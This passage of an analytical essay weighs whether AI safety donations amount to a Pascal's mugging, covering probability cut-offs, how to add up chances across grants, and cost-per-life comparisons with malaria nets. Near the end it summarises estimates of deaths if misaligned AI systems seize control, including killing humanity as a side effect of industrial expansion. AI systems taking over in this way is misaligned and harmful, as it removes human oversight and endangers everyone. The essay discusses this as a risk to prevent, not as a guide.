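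- It is *non-transitive*: it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. Unless a theory is timid, a large enough increase in the benefit always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A long enough series of slight falls can reduce the probability to any level above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

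A discount threshold is a form of timidity. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million accepts 13,808 of the devil's exchanges and refuses the next, although it offers ten times as many years for almost the same probability. The threshold doesn't protect them either, because they now hold a ticket with barely a one-in-a-million chance of working. They would stop after 9,205 exchanges with Buffon's threshold and after 35,214 with Monton's. Kosonen concludes that no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable gambles, though a vague boundary might make the problem less severe. Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger a one-in-10-quadrillion chance, which Monton's threshold excludes, but it would not exclude the mugger if Pascal had said one in a quadrillion.

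Under a one-in-a-million threshold, a $1 million grant counts in full at Zhang's price, but a $999,000 grant counts for nothing. Another argument, adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, makes such jumps hard to accept. A rescue program has a 1.005-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 people. In the cases where it would work, an improved version has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999, so at worst it saves one person fewer. But the improved version's overall chance of saving 10,000 is slightly below one in a million, so someone using the threshold has to prefer the original.

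Thresholds also permit harm to large groups. Kosonen imagines someone firing into the air to entertain a crowd of 20,000, with the bullet certain to hit one of them. Each person has a one-in-20,000 chance of being shot, so under Buffon's rule everyone should ignore that chance and welcome the excitement.

Recklessness also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. Kosonen notes that effective altruists who reasoned this way might have to accept Pascal's original wager and give their 10% to the local church, mosque or synagogue. Giving up transitivity has drawbacks too, since someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option they started with and less money.

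Beckstead and Thomas don't say which feature to accept, and their result doesn't settle whether a donor should act on a chance of one in a million. A timid theory doesn't have to ignore that chance. It might instead limit how much any outcome can be worth. Even if averting a catastrophe counted for no more than saving the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of doing so would still be worth 8,000 lives. A reckless theory also favors the $1 million grant over keeping the money, but it would favor giving the money to a mugger instead if he promised a large enough payoff.

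## Whether to judge the grant, the donor or the whole cause

Suppose donors make 10,000 grants of $100,000 each, and every grant has a one-in-10-million chance of averting an existential catastrophe. Together the grants cost $1 billion and, if their chances add up, lower the risk by 10 basis points, or one in 1,000. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would reject every grant when judging them one at a time, but would approve the same work as a single program.

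The chance depends on how much of the money is considered at once, even though the research is the same. A critic can make the chance as small as they like by dividing the billion dollars further, since each $10 has only a one-in-100-billion chance. A fundraiser can make it larger by combining applications, and needs only ten to reach one in a million.

Donors who maximize expected value don't have this problem. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, each grant saves 800 lives in expectation and the program saves 8 million, however it is divided. A donor who uses a cut-off has to decide which probability to compare with it.

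### What could count as one decision

The table applies Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point to four possible units. It leaves out diminishing returns, so the chances for the largest sums are somewhat too high.

| Unit | Example | Money | Chance of averting a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grant | A typical request | $100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| A donor's lifetime giving | $5,000 a year for 40 years | $200,000 | 1 in 5 million |
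| A donor's lifetime giving | $50,000 a year for 40 years | $2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| A foundation's portfolio | Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2026 | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everyone's spending | The main funders' expected total for 2026 | $1.85 billion | 1 in 540 |

A donor can argue for judging each grant alone because the grant is what they are deciding about. But if everyone reasons this way, they may all ignore a harm that they could have prevented together. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) raise this objection to regulators who ignore small risks in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. Suppose a new chemical has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing each person in the world. In a town of 500 people, the chance of a death is one in 2 million, so the town council ignores it. If every council does the same, about eight people die worldwide.

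Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a regulator would therefore have to apply the cut-off to the whole population over time, which nobody can do without predicting what other chemicals people will introduce. A donor would likewise have to forecast everyone else's grants, but for AI safety a rough forecast is enough. At Zhang's price, the forecast of this year's spending could be 1,800 times too high and the actual spending would still lower existential risk by one in a million.

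Adding up risks over a lifetime works well for seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, so a driver who ignores any risk smaller than that and decides again at every mile will never wear a belt. But a donor's lifetime total depends on their income and age. At Zhang's price, someone who gives $25,000 a year for 40 years reaches one in a million, and someone who gives $5,000 a year never does, even if both support the same research group.

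Readers of the essay found similar oddities. One asked about a person who will drive only one mile in their life, and the author accepted that a seat belt might then be excessive. The same reader asked whether 250 miles of driving and 250 miles of cycling should be counted together, and the author was inclined to group all decisions that might kill the same person. By that logic, a donor could combine grants for AI safety and pandemic prevention, since both are meant to prevent extinction.

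A foundation sets rules and budgets for hundreds of grants at once, so it has good reason to judge its portfolio as a whole. But a hopeless grant can then be approved because the others are strong. The same essay describes a hypothetical researcher called Goofus, whose work has a one-in-10^20 chance of averting a catastrophe, and recommends giving the money to a near-term charity instead. Yet it also treats a $10 gift as part of humanity's total spending on existential risk, and Goofus could claim that his work is part of the same effort. A donor can still turn him down without setting a minimum probability, because a $100,000 grant to him would cost $10^21 per basis point of risk averted, far above anyone's funding bar.

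The broadest option is to judge everyone's spending together. In an example from the discussion of the essay, eight billion people each choose between a small nuisance and a one-in-a-million chance of something agonizing. They all ignore chances below a cut-off slightly above one in a million, so they accept the risk, and about 8,000 of them suffer. The essay's author was willing to call those people unlucky, but leaned toward adding up the risks if each person were gambling with someone else's safety. Donors to AI safety are mostly trying to protect other people, so on this view they should add up their chances.

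It is hard to say who "everyone" includes. Kosonen asks whether it includes children, animals, aliens and AI systems. She imagines many planets that each face an asteroid and have one defense system, which will almost certainly miss. If the people on each planet consider only their own chance of success, they don't fire and every planet is lost, whereas if they consider all the planets together, they fire and probably save at least one. But then whether they should fire at their own asteroid depends on whether strangers in another galaxy face one too.

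Some causes would fall below a one-in-a-million cut-off even when judged as a whole. NASA's entire Spaceguard Survey, for example, had a one-in-3-billion chance of preventing extinction.

### How naive discounting depends on the description

The same difficulty arises within a single choice. The simplest kind of cut-off, which Kosonen calls "naive discounting", ignores any outcome with a probability below the threshold. What it ignores depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she gives the example of a very narrowly defined outcome, a pandemic that causes an existential catastrophe between one and two in the afternoon on January 4, 2055.

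Toby Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the next 100 years. Spread evenly over the century, that is about one in 26 million for any particular hour. Someone who considers each hour separately and ignores chances below one in a million will therefore ignore the whole 3% risk. Kosonen says it would be mad to ignore a high risk on this basis, but she doesn't see how naive discounting can avoid doing so.

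One repair is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome. That still divides outcomes too finely if each extra second of civilization adds a little value, and the donor could then ignore a large chance of making a difference. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe, and humanity's future afterward could take any of a million equally likely courses, no two equally good. Each course has a one-in-10-million chance, so the donor would ignore them all.

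To reach the critic's conclusion, we have to sort futures into three groups: those where catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, those where it never happens, and those where the donor's money decides. Kosonen considers this an arbitrary way to sort them. It seems natural enough for someone who wants to know whether their money matters, but it leads to another problem, which she illustrates with a deliberately high threshold of 2%:

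| Option | Risk of an AI catastrophe | Other lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |

A donor who compares two options at a time prefers pure AI safety to the malaria charity, because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. The same donor prefers the malaria charity to mixed AI safety, because a one-point difference doesn't count and the malaria charity saves two lives rather than one. But the donor also prefers mixed AI safety to pure AI safety, because the difference is again only one point and mixed AI safety saves one life while pure AI safety saves none. These preferences form a cycle because the donor counts a two-point difference but ignores each of the one-point differences that make it up.

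Comparing all three options at once avoids the circular ranking, and the malaria charity wins. But without the mixed option, the donor would have chosen pure AI safety, so an option the donor rejects has changed which of the other two is best.

### Parfit on small chances

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counts ignoring very small chances among five mistakes in what he calls moral mathematics. He accepts that a one-in-a-million risk of killing a single person may not be worth considering. But he imagines nuclear engineers who ignore chances that small, even though each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, the engineers run the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 63%.

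Parfit thinks we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it may affect very many people or when people will take the same chance many times. He illustrates the first exception with an American presidential election in which one vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding the result. With 200 million Americans, the vote is worth casting if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up to vote.

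An AI safety grant clearly qualifies under the first exception, since a catastrophe could affect everyone. But Parfit states that exception so broadly ("When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored") that it would also justify handing money to Pascal's mugger, who promises an enormous reward he will almost certainly not deliver. The second exception is more useful to a defender of AI safety, because it applies only where many small chances add up to a large one.

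Thornley (2026) argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high risk doesn't by itself answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, using the example of the coin that decides between heaven and hell. One reader replied with a case in which someone can take a vast number of actions that together are certain to save everyone from hell, though each requires a sacrifice and has only a tiny chance of succeeding. A person who worried about Pascal's mugging might refuse every one and send everyone to hell. The reader saw work on AI safety the same way, since many altruists could together make a significant difference to the risk even if each makes only a tiny one.

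### Separate chances and shared ones

That reply assumes that the chances add up, and in Pascal's mugging they don't. If Bostrom's Pascal pays the mugger 10,000 times, the chance that the mugger is honest is still one in 10 quadrillion. Kosonen makes this point with an enormous crowd who all face the same mugger. He either has magic powers or doesn't, so the crowd can ignore him just as one person can. If Pascal instead paid 10,000 unrelated muggers, the chance that at least one was honest would be about one in a trillion.

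The distinction also matters for ordinary bets. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, considers a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. A cautious person might refuse one toss but accept 100, because the chance of losing money overall is about one in 2,300. But if a single toss settles all 100 bets, repetition doesn't make the gamble safer, because the person has an even chance of losing $10,000.

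AI safety grants lie somewhere between these cases. They share some conditions, since none of them can avert a catastrophe that was never coming, but they can also succeed or fail for separate reasons. Let *s* be the chance that all the shared conditions hold, and *p* each grant's overall chance of averting a catastrophe. If the grants otherwise succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough, then the chance that *n* grants avert a catastrophe is:

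*s* × [1 − (1 − *p*/*s*)^*n*]

The next table uses 10,000 grants, each with a one-in-10-million chance.

| Chance that the shared conditions hold | Chance that the program averts a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,005 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,051 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,580 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

In the top row, the only shared condition is that a catastrophe would otherwise happen, and the grants' chances add up almost exactly. In the bottom row, every condition is shared, as with the mugger, and the 9,999 grants after the first add nothing. In the rows between, the program's chance of success can't exceed the chance that the shared conditions hold. So someone who rejects the whole program using a one-in-a-million cut-off has to believe either that there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that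 *any* of this work can help, or that each grant's chance is much smaller than one in 10 million.

The rough estimate for the Lyptus Research grant gives an idea of how much the chances of success depend on conditions shared across grants. It used a 1-in-10 chance that a catastrophe would otherwise happen, a 1-in-5 chance that the work would still matter by then, and a 1-in-10 chance that a company or government would use it. The last two conditions are partly shared, because a new kind of AI system could make many current tests useless at once, and a hostile government could ignore all of them. If all three conditions were completely shared, there would be a 1-in-500 chance that they all hold, and 10,000 grants would still have about a 1-in-1,270 chance of averting a catastrophe.

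A program that combines technical research with policy work should do better, because a change that makes the tests obsolete might not make the laws obsolete. AI safety funding therefore looks much more like a set of asteroid defenses than repeated payments to one mugger.

This doesn't protect the program from an error in the estimated cost of reducing existential risk, which would affect every grant at once. If reducing the risk by one basis point costs 1,000 times Zhang's figure, the whole $1 billion program has only a one-in-a-million chance of averting an existential catastrophe.

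Adding up many grants doesn't make the program a safe bet either. Even with separate chances, 10,000 grants have a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. A program that removed all of a 10% risk would still have a 90% chance of making no difference, because most of the time no catastrophe was coming. Zhao argues that in a long series of decisions, nearly everyone, including cautious people, should prefer the higher expected value, because a good overall result becomes very likely. But he excludes series in which the stakes of one decision far outweigh all the others, and a chance to save eight billion lives could easily far outweigh everything else a donor decides in a lifetime.

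### Whether other donors' grants count

A reader of the *Summary* of Kosonen's work objects to adding up chances across people, because an individual can choose only among the options available to her, and what everyone could achieve together isn't one of them. If the other 9,999 grants will go ahead whatever a donor does, she is choosing between 9,999 grants and 10,000. Her decision changes the chance of catastrophe by one in 10 million, and she can't take credit for the whole program's one in 1,000.

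Parfit partly agrees. He imagines someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that if they save the arm, somebody else will certainly save the life. They should save the arm, because the life doesn't depend on them. But he also thinks an act can be wrong because of what a group does together. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither makes a difference, yet both act wrongly. The point about groups doesn't give a donor credit for grants that others would have made anyway. It matters most when each person's contribution is unnecessary because the others have done enough, whereas an AI safety grant has its own small chance of averting a catastrophe.

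Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small chances doesn't undermine the case for protecting the far future. She answers the claim that one person makes no difference by asking whether people should consider what they can achieve together. If they should, then even Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of a one-in-100,000 chance from spending $1 billion is large enough to count. If they shouldn't, then people who ignore small chances will let an asteroid hit the Earth when together they could almost certainly have stopped it, which is a strong reason not to ignore small chances.

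Kosonen lists several possible reasons for a donor to think collectively. One is that people should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. Zhao defends a version of this by arguing that someone who wants others to follow a rule but breaks it themselves is claiming an exemption they can't justify.

Another reason comes from evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the act that would lead them to expect the best outcome. A donor's choice is evidence about what similar donors will choose. If her decision to give meant that nine others like her would also give $100,000, their combined chance would be one in a million. But if it raised the probability of each similar donor giving by only one percentage point, there would have to be 900 such donors for her to expect nine more gifts. The reader of the *Summary* finds this theory plausible but doubts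 that the connection matters enough, unless we also count similar people across a vast multiverse.

The same reader is not persuaded by the asteroid example. Nobody chooses the rule that everyone else follows, so the reader sees no reason to care that the rule would be disastrous if everyone followed it. That is a reasonable reply for one donor whose choice influences nobody. A comment on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar distinction. A driver who finds a reason not to wear a seat belt today will probably use it again tomorrow, so it makes sense to consider those drives together, but the driver has no comparable influence over humanity's strategy for existential risk.

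The most defensible approach is to judge together everything the decision covers. A foundation that adopts a rule for 10,000 grants is deciding on all of them, so it should consider the whole program's one-in-1,000 chance. An adviser whose standard many donors follow is in a similar position. A donor who commits to a lifetime plan should consider the plan, and one who makes a single gift that influences nobody should consider the gift.

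On this view, a foundation with a one-in-a-million cut-off can fund a $100,000 grant that an independent donor with the same cut-off has to ignore. Donors could exploit this awkward difference. Ten of them could each put $100,000 into a pot and draw lots for control of the $1 million. The winner would have a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and could act on it. Before the draw, though, each donor has a one-in-10 chance of winning and so a one-in-10-million chance of averting the catastrophe themselves, the same chance they would have had to ignore if they had given the money directly.

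## Whether the case needs an enormous future

Pascal's mugger succeeds because nothing limits what he can promise. If only people alive today count, he can offer at most about eight billion lives, which is too few for the mugging to work. At the one-in-10-quadrillion odds that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger, a promise to save everyone on Earth is worth less than a millionth of a life, so a donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should pay less than half a cent for it.

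We can test the case for AI safety work by asking whether the work would still be worth funding if future generations counted for nothing. Some people leave them out on principle because they hold a *person-affecting view*, on which bringing a happy person into existence has no value, or much less than helping someone who already exists. There is also a political reason to leave them out. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the usual argument from the size of the future, because it implies that they should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

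### What a present life costs

One basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 expected deaths, so dividing the cost of averting one basis point by 800,000 gives the expected cost of saving one person alive today. The last column of the table shows how many people a catastrophe would have to kill for AI safety to save lives at $5,000 each.

| Source of the price | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life | Lives at stake needed to match $5,000 a life |
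|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's median | $27 million | $33 | 53 million |
| Zhang | $100 million | $125 | 200 million |
| Habryka | $1 billion | $1,250 | 2 billion |
| Break-even | $4 billion | $5,000 | 8 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $10 billion | $12,500 | 20 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's pandemic project | $20 billion | $25,000 | 40 billion |
| Jones's baseline | $870 billion | $1.1 million | 1.7 trillion |
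| Tarsney's pessimistic case | $5 quadrillion | $6 billion | 10^16 |

At Zhang's and Habryka's cost figures, AI safety beats the best global health charities even if only people alive today count. At Greaves and MacAskill's, 20 billion lives would have to be at stake, about 12 billion more than are alive today. About 130 million babies are born each year, so counting everyone born over the next 90 years or so equally with people alive today would make up the difference. Only Tarsney's figure requires a future on the scale of Bostrom's billion years on Earth.

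Holden Karnofsky takes a similar position in the Cold Takes post *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*. He thinks the risk from AI is so large and neglected that it would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people it affects. He is less convinced that people should work on such risks when they are very small.

The $5,000 figure is close to GiveWell's current estimates. GiveWell looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, and its *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost per life saved, for money it directed from 2022 to 2024, at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. AI safety would match those costs at $2.8 billion and $4.4 billion per basis point.

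These averages overstate how much good a donor would do by adding money to global health today. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each. GiveWell rates the grant at 16 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark, but it funds anything above six times. For a smaller net campaign in the same country, also rated at 16 times, GiveWell estimated $3,700 per life. A similar grant rated just above six times would cost about $10,000 per life, which raises the break-even price for AI safety to around $8 billion per basis point.

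On Zhang's estimate of the cost of reducing the risk, spending the $276 million on AI safety instead would have saved an expected 2.2 million people alive today, 33 times as many as the nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, it would have saved an expected 22,000, a third as many as the nets. Even on Zhang's estimate, the money would have had only a one-in-3,600 chance of averting a catastrophe, whereas the nets will almost certainly save thousands of children.

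Leaving out future generations therefore addresses the objection that the payoff is absurdly large, but not the objection that the chance is too small. At the break-even price of $4 billion per 0.01 percentage point of risk, a $100,000 grant has a one-in-400-million chance of averting a catastrophe. A donor who ignores chances below one in a million would still reject the grant, even though it saves as many lives in expectation as $100,000 spent on global health.

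### Lifland's comparison

In 2022 several writers argued that people could make AI risk a priority without caring about future generations. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested this by estimating what it costs to save a present life through different causes. For AI, Lifland started from an 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%, and assumed that the spending would have to last 30 years. Removing a hundredth of a 10% risk for $3 billion comes to $375 per life. For existential risk in general, Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction gave $125 to $1,250 per life. The comparable figures were $4,500 for GiveWell's charities and $450 for animal welfare, after converting animals into human equivalents.

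AI safety is 12 times as cost-effective as global health in these figures, but Lifland concluded that *strongly* favoring it may require caring about future people. The estimates are so rough that Lifland treated causes within a factor of 10 or even 100 of each other as about equal. Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also thought that being "merely 4-20X better" did not make a cause the clear choice.

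One reader objected that the $125 to $1,250 range is what Zhang would pay, not an estimate of what existential risk work achieves, and suspected that it already reflected the value of future lives. Zhang replied that work chosen for the sake of the far future could still be the cheapest way to save people alive today, because those who chose it had been much more willing than global health donors to consider strange and uncertain ideas. But he admitted his numbers came from an afternoon of relatively clear thinking and a few days of less careful thought. By comparison, GiveWell says 70,000 hours of research a year support its recommendations.

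This difference in effort is a good reason to want a wide margin. Zhang's cost per life is a fortieth of $5,000, so AI safety would still save lives for less even if its true effect were a tenth of what he supposes. Habryka's cost per life is lower than $5,000 by only a factor of four, about the same as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of GiveWell's estimate for its Congo grant.

Lifland also disputed that such calculations never come close to breaking even. One of the essays under discussion had said that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which global health charities could save for about $30 million. Its author doubted that anyone would ask for $30 million to achieve so little. Lifland pointed out that this price works out to $3 billion per basis point of risk averted, only three times the top of Zhang's range, a difference well within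 the error of the estimates.

Diminishing returns could also eliminate the margin. In a comment on Lifland's essay, Benjamin Todd put the break-even point at $234 billion per percentage point of existential risk averted, or $2.3 billion per basis point, based on a lower cost per life than today's. He thought the first percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's charities. The next might cost more than $100 billion, which would save lives less than twice as cheaply. Since he expected donors and governments to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming decades, he thought someone who cared only about the present could easily prefer malaria nets. In his view, making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, which is far less than the value implied by calculations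 that count 10^52 future lives.

### Counting years instead of lives

People saved from malaria are usually small children, while extinction would kill people of all ages. Lewis accounted for this difference in 2018 by counting years of life. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so he assumed that each person had 32.5 years left, for a total of 247 billion years. At his assumed price of $100 billion per basis point, his model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

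As in Sempere's simulation, a few extreme draws make the average misleadingly high. Lewis also reports that $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about $3,000 per year. Malaria nets are far cheaper. If $5,000 saves a child with 60 years left to live, each year costs about $83. Lewis accepts that reducing existential risk is unlikely to be the best buy on a person-affecting view, but thinks it compares well with health care in rich countries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that anything under $100,000 per healthy year usually counts as reasonable there.

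Lewis's conclusion depends on his high price per basis point. With Zhang's price, the same population figures give about $4 per year of life, 20 times cheaper than nets.

The date of the catastrophe also matters. If the catastrophe is decades away, many people alive today will have died before it comes, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. To estimate the effect, suppose that people's remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, and that nets save a year of life for $83.

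| When the catastrophe would come | Average years lost per person alive today | Break-even cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | $2.7 billion |
| In 10 years | 31 | $2.0 billion |
| In 30 years | 16 | $1.0 billion |
| In 50 years | 6 | $375 million |

At Habryka's price of $1 billion, AI safety spending is more cost-effective than bed nets if the danger is ten years away, equally cost-effective at 30 years and less so at 50. At Zhang's price, it is more cost-effective than nets in every row of the table. On a person-affecting view, people who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a stronger case for this spending than people who expect it late in the century, even if both groups agree on the total risk.

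Someone can reject the value of creating happy people without accepting this penalty for distance. Lewis describes a view that counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, on which a bomb with a 1,000-year timer is as bad as one that goes off today. Carl Shulman replied that almost any action changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes the identity of nearly everyone not yet conceived. If so, the existence of almost every particular person in the distant future depends on what we do. To count these people, the view has to consider how many people there will be instead of who they are, which makes it harder to explain why additional people don't count.

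Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities counts only the next 120 to 180 years. It finds that a project that averts 1.5 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion, or one basis point per $667 million, does about ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. In her most cautious scenario, the project averts roughly a tenth as much risk per dollar and does slightly less good than nets. Her results imply that about 1.3 trillion years of life are at stake, roughly four times what people alive today have left. If only people alive today counted, the project would do about two and a half times as much good as nets, instead of ten.

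Duffy found stronger competition from animal welfare. Using Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much chickens can suffer, she found that campaigns against cages for hens beat every existential risk project she considered possible. But a donor who cares only about beings alive today can't count most of this benefit. As a reader of Lifland's essay noted, farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so reforms mostly help birds that haven't hatched yet.

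All these figures assume ordinary lifespans. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) also considers only existing people but supposes that superintelligent AI could cure aging. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40, so averting an AI catastrophe would save 35 times as many years per person. But a child saved by a malaria net would also benefit from the cure, so the comparison with nets returns to roughly one life for one life, and the break-even price returns to about $4 billion per basis point.

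Bostrom's assumption, however, weakens the case for safety work that delays AI. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately gives existing people a longer life expectancy than never launching it, provided the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. About 170,000 people die every day, roughly equal to the expected deaths from a fifth of a basis point of extinction risk. If AI would otherwise have prevented nearly all of those deaths, a policy that delays it by a year has to reduce extinction risk by almost 80 basis points to save more existing people than die because of the delay. This counts against long pauses and in favor of research that makes AI safer without slowing it down. Bostrom still finds that a delay of a few years is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety research is making progress.

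### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The figure of 800,000 lives per basis point applies to extinction, but many of the prices are for reducing existential risk. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25% if misaligned AI systems seize control. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected death toll is roughly half of everyone alive.

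The reasoning is that AI systems with no interest in people would probably kill everyone as a side effect of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources these systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive might be enough for them to do so. A reader of the post put the chance that AI systems would care even that much at no more than 10 to 15%. The post calls the subject very speculative.

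If an AI takeover would kill half of humanity on average, averting a basis point of takeover risk saves 400,000 present lives instead of 800,000. Zhang's price is then $250 per life, and the break-even price falls to $2 billion per basis point. This adjustment probably goes too far because it counts only deaths, and people who survive under AI rule may lose much of what makes their lives good.

Projects that aim to limit a catastrophe instead of preventing it may do little for people alive today. A refuge that keeps 10,000 people alive through a disaster may save the human species, but it saves almost nobody now living, so nearly all its value lies in future generations. Zhang acknowledged that some of the projects he found most promising were of this kind, so his prices should look somewhat worse to someone who counts only present lives. Other projects look better when all deaths count,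 because they also prevent smaller disasters. One reader of Lewis's essay thought this could make existential risk work ten times as valuable to people alive now. That is easier to believe about pandemics, which come in all sizes, than about an AI takeover.

### Whether averting extinction secures a vast future

Donors who do count the far future usually multiply the reduction in risk by the number of people who might ever live. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Vasco Grilo illustrates this by multiplying a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar by an expected 1.4 × 10^52 future lives, which gives 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. Numbers like this make the giving resemble Pascal's mugging, and Grilo thinks the multiplication is a mistake.

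Grilo objects that the multiplication assumes humanity has the same chance of an astronomically good future after a project averts extinction as it has in general. He expects the probability taken from extinction to move mostly to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to a pen that goes missing from a desk during a ten-minute absence. The pen could in principle be 180 million kilometers away, the distance light travels in that time, but it is far more likely to be in the next room than near Mars. If a project's effect falls off exponentially as futures become more valuable, the project adds practically nothing to the chance of the best ones.

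In reply, Fin Moorhouse imagined a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way home is a dangerous week on a raft. If she survives, she gains the rest of a normal life, not just one more week. Owen Cotton-Barratt made the same point about averting any death, unless doing so only postpones it by moments.

The right comparison depends on whether AI is a single danger that humanity can get past or the first of many, which is the question in the Time of Perils dispute. Grilo assumes an exponential decline, which guarantees his conclusion. But people who multiply by 10^52 also rely on an assumption, that nothing else will cut the future short. Grilo says he knows of no action whose measured benefits have lasted more than a few centuries. That is a fair reason to doubt the largest numbers, though nobody has been able to measure what happens after averting an extinction.

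Moorhouse also described how Grilo's conclusion could hold even if there is only one danger. The castaway might wait two months for a ship that is certain to come, and return in permanently worse health. Similarly, the measures that prevent extinction could rule out the best futures, for instance if a government kept AI under control by making itself impossible to remove.

The case based on present lives needs much less than the case Grilo attacks. Averting a catastrophe has to keep people safe for several decades, not millions of years, and the case fails only if the disaster comes back almost at once. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, postponing an immediate extinction by ten years gives each person alive today about nine more years on average. At around $625 million per basis point, that is as cost-effective as malaria nets, so the postponement alone would justify Zhang's price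 but not Habryka's.
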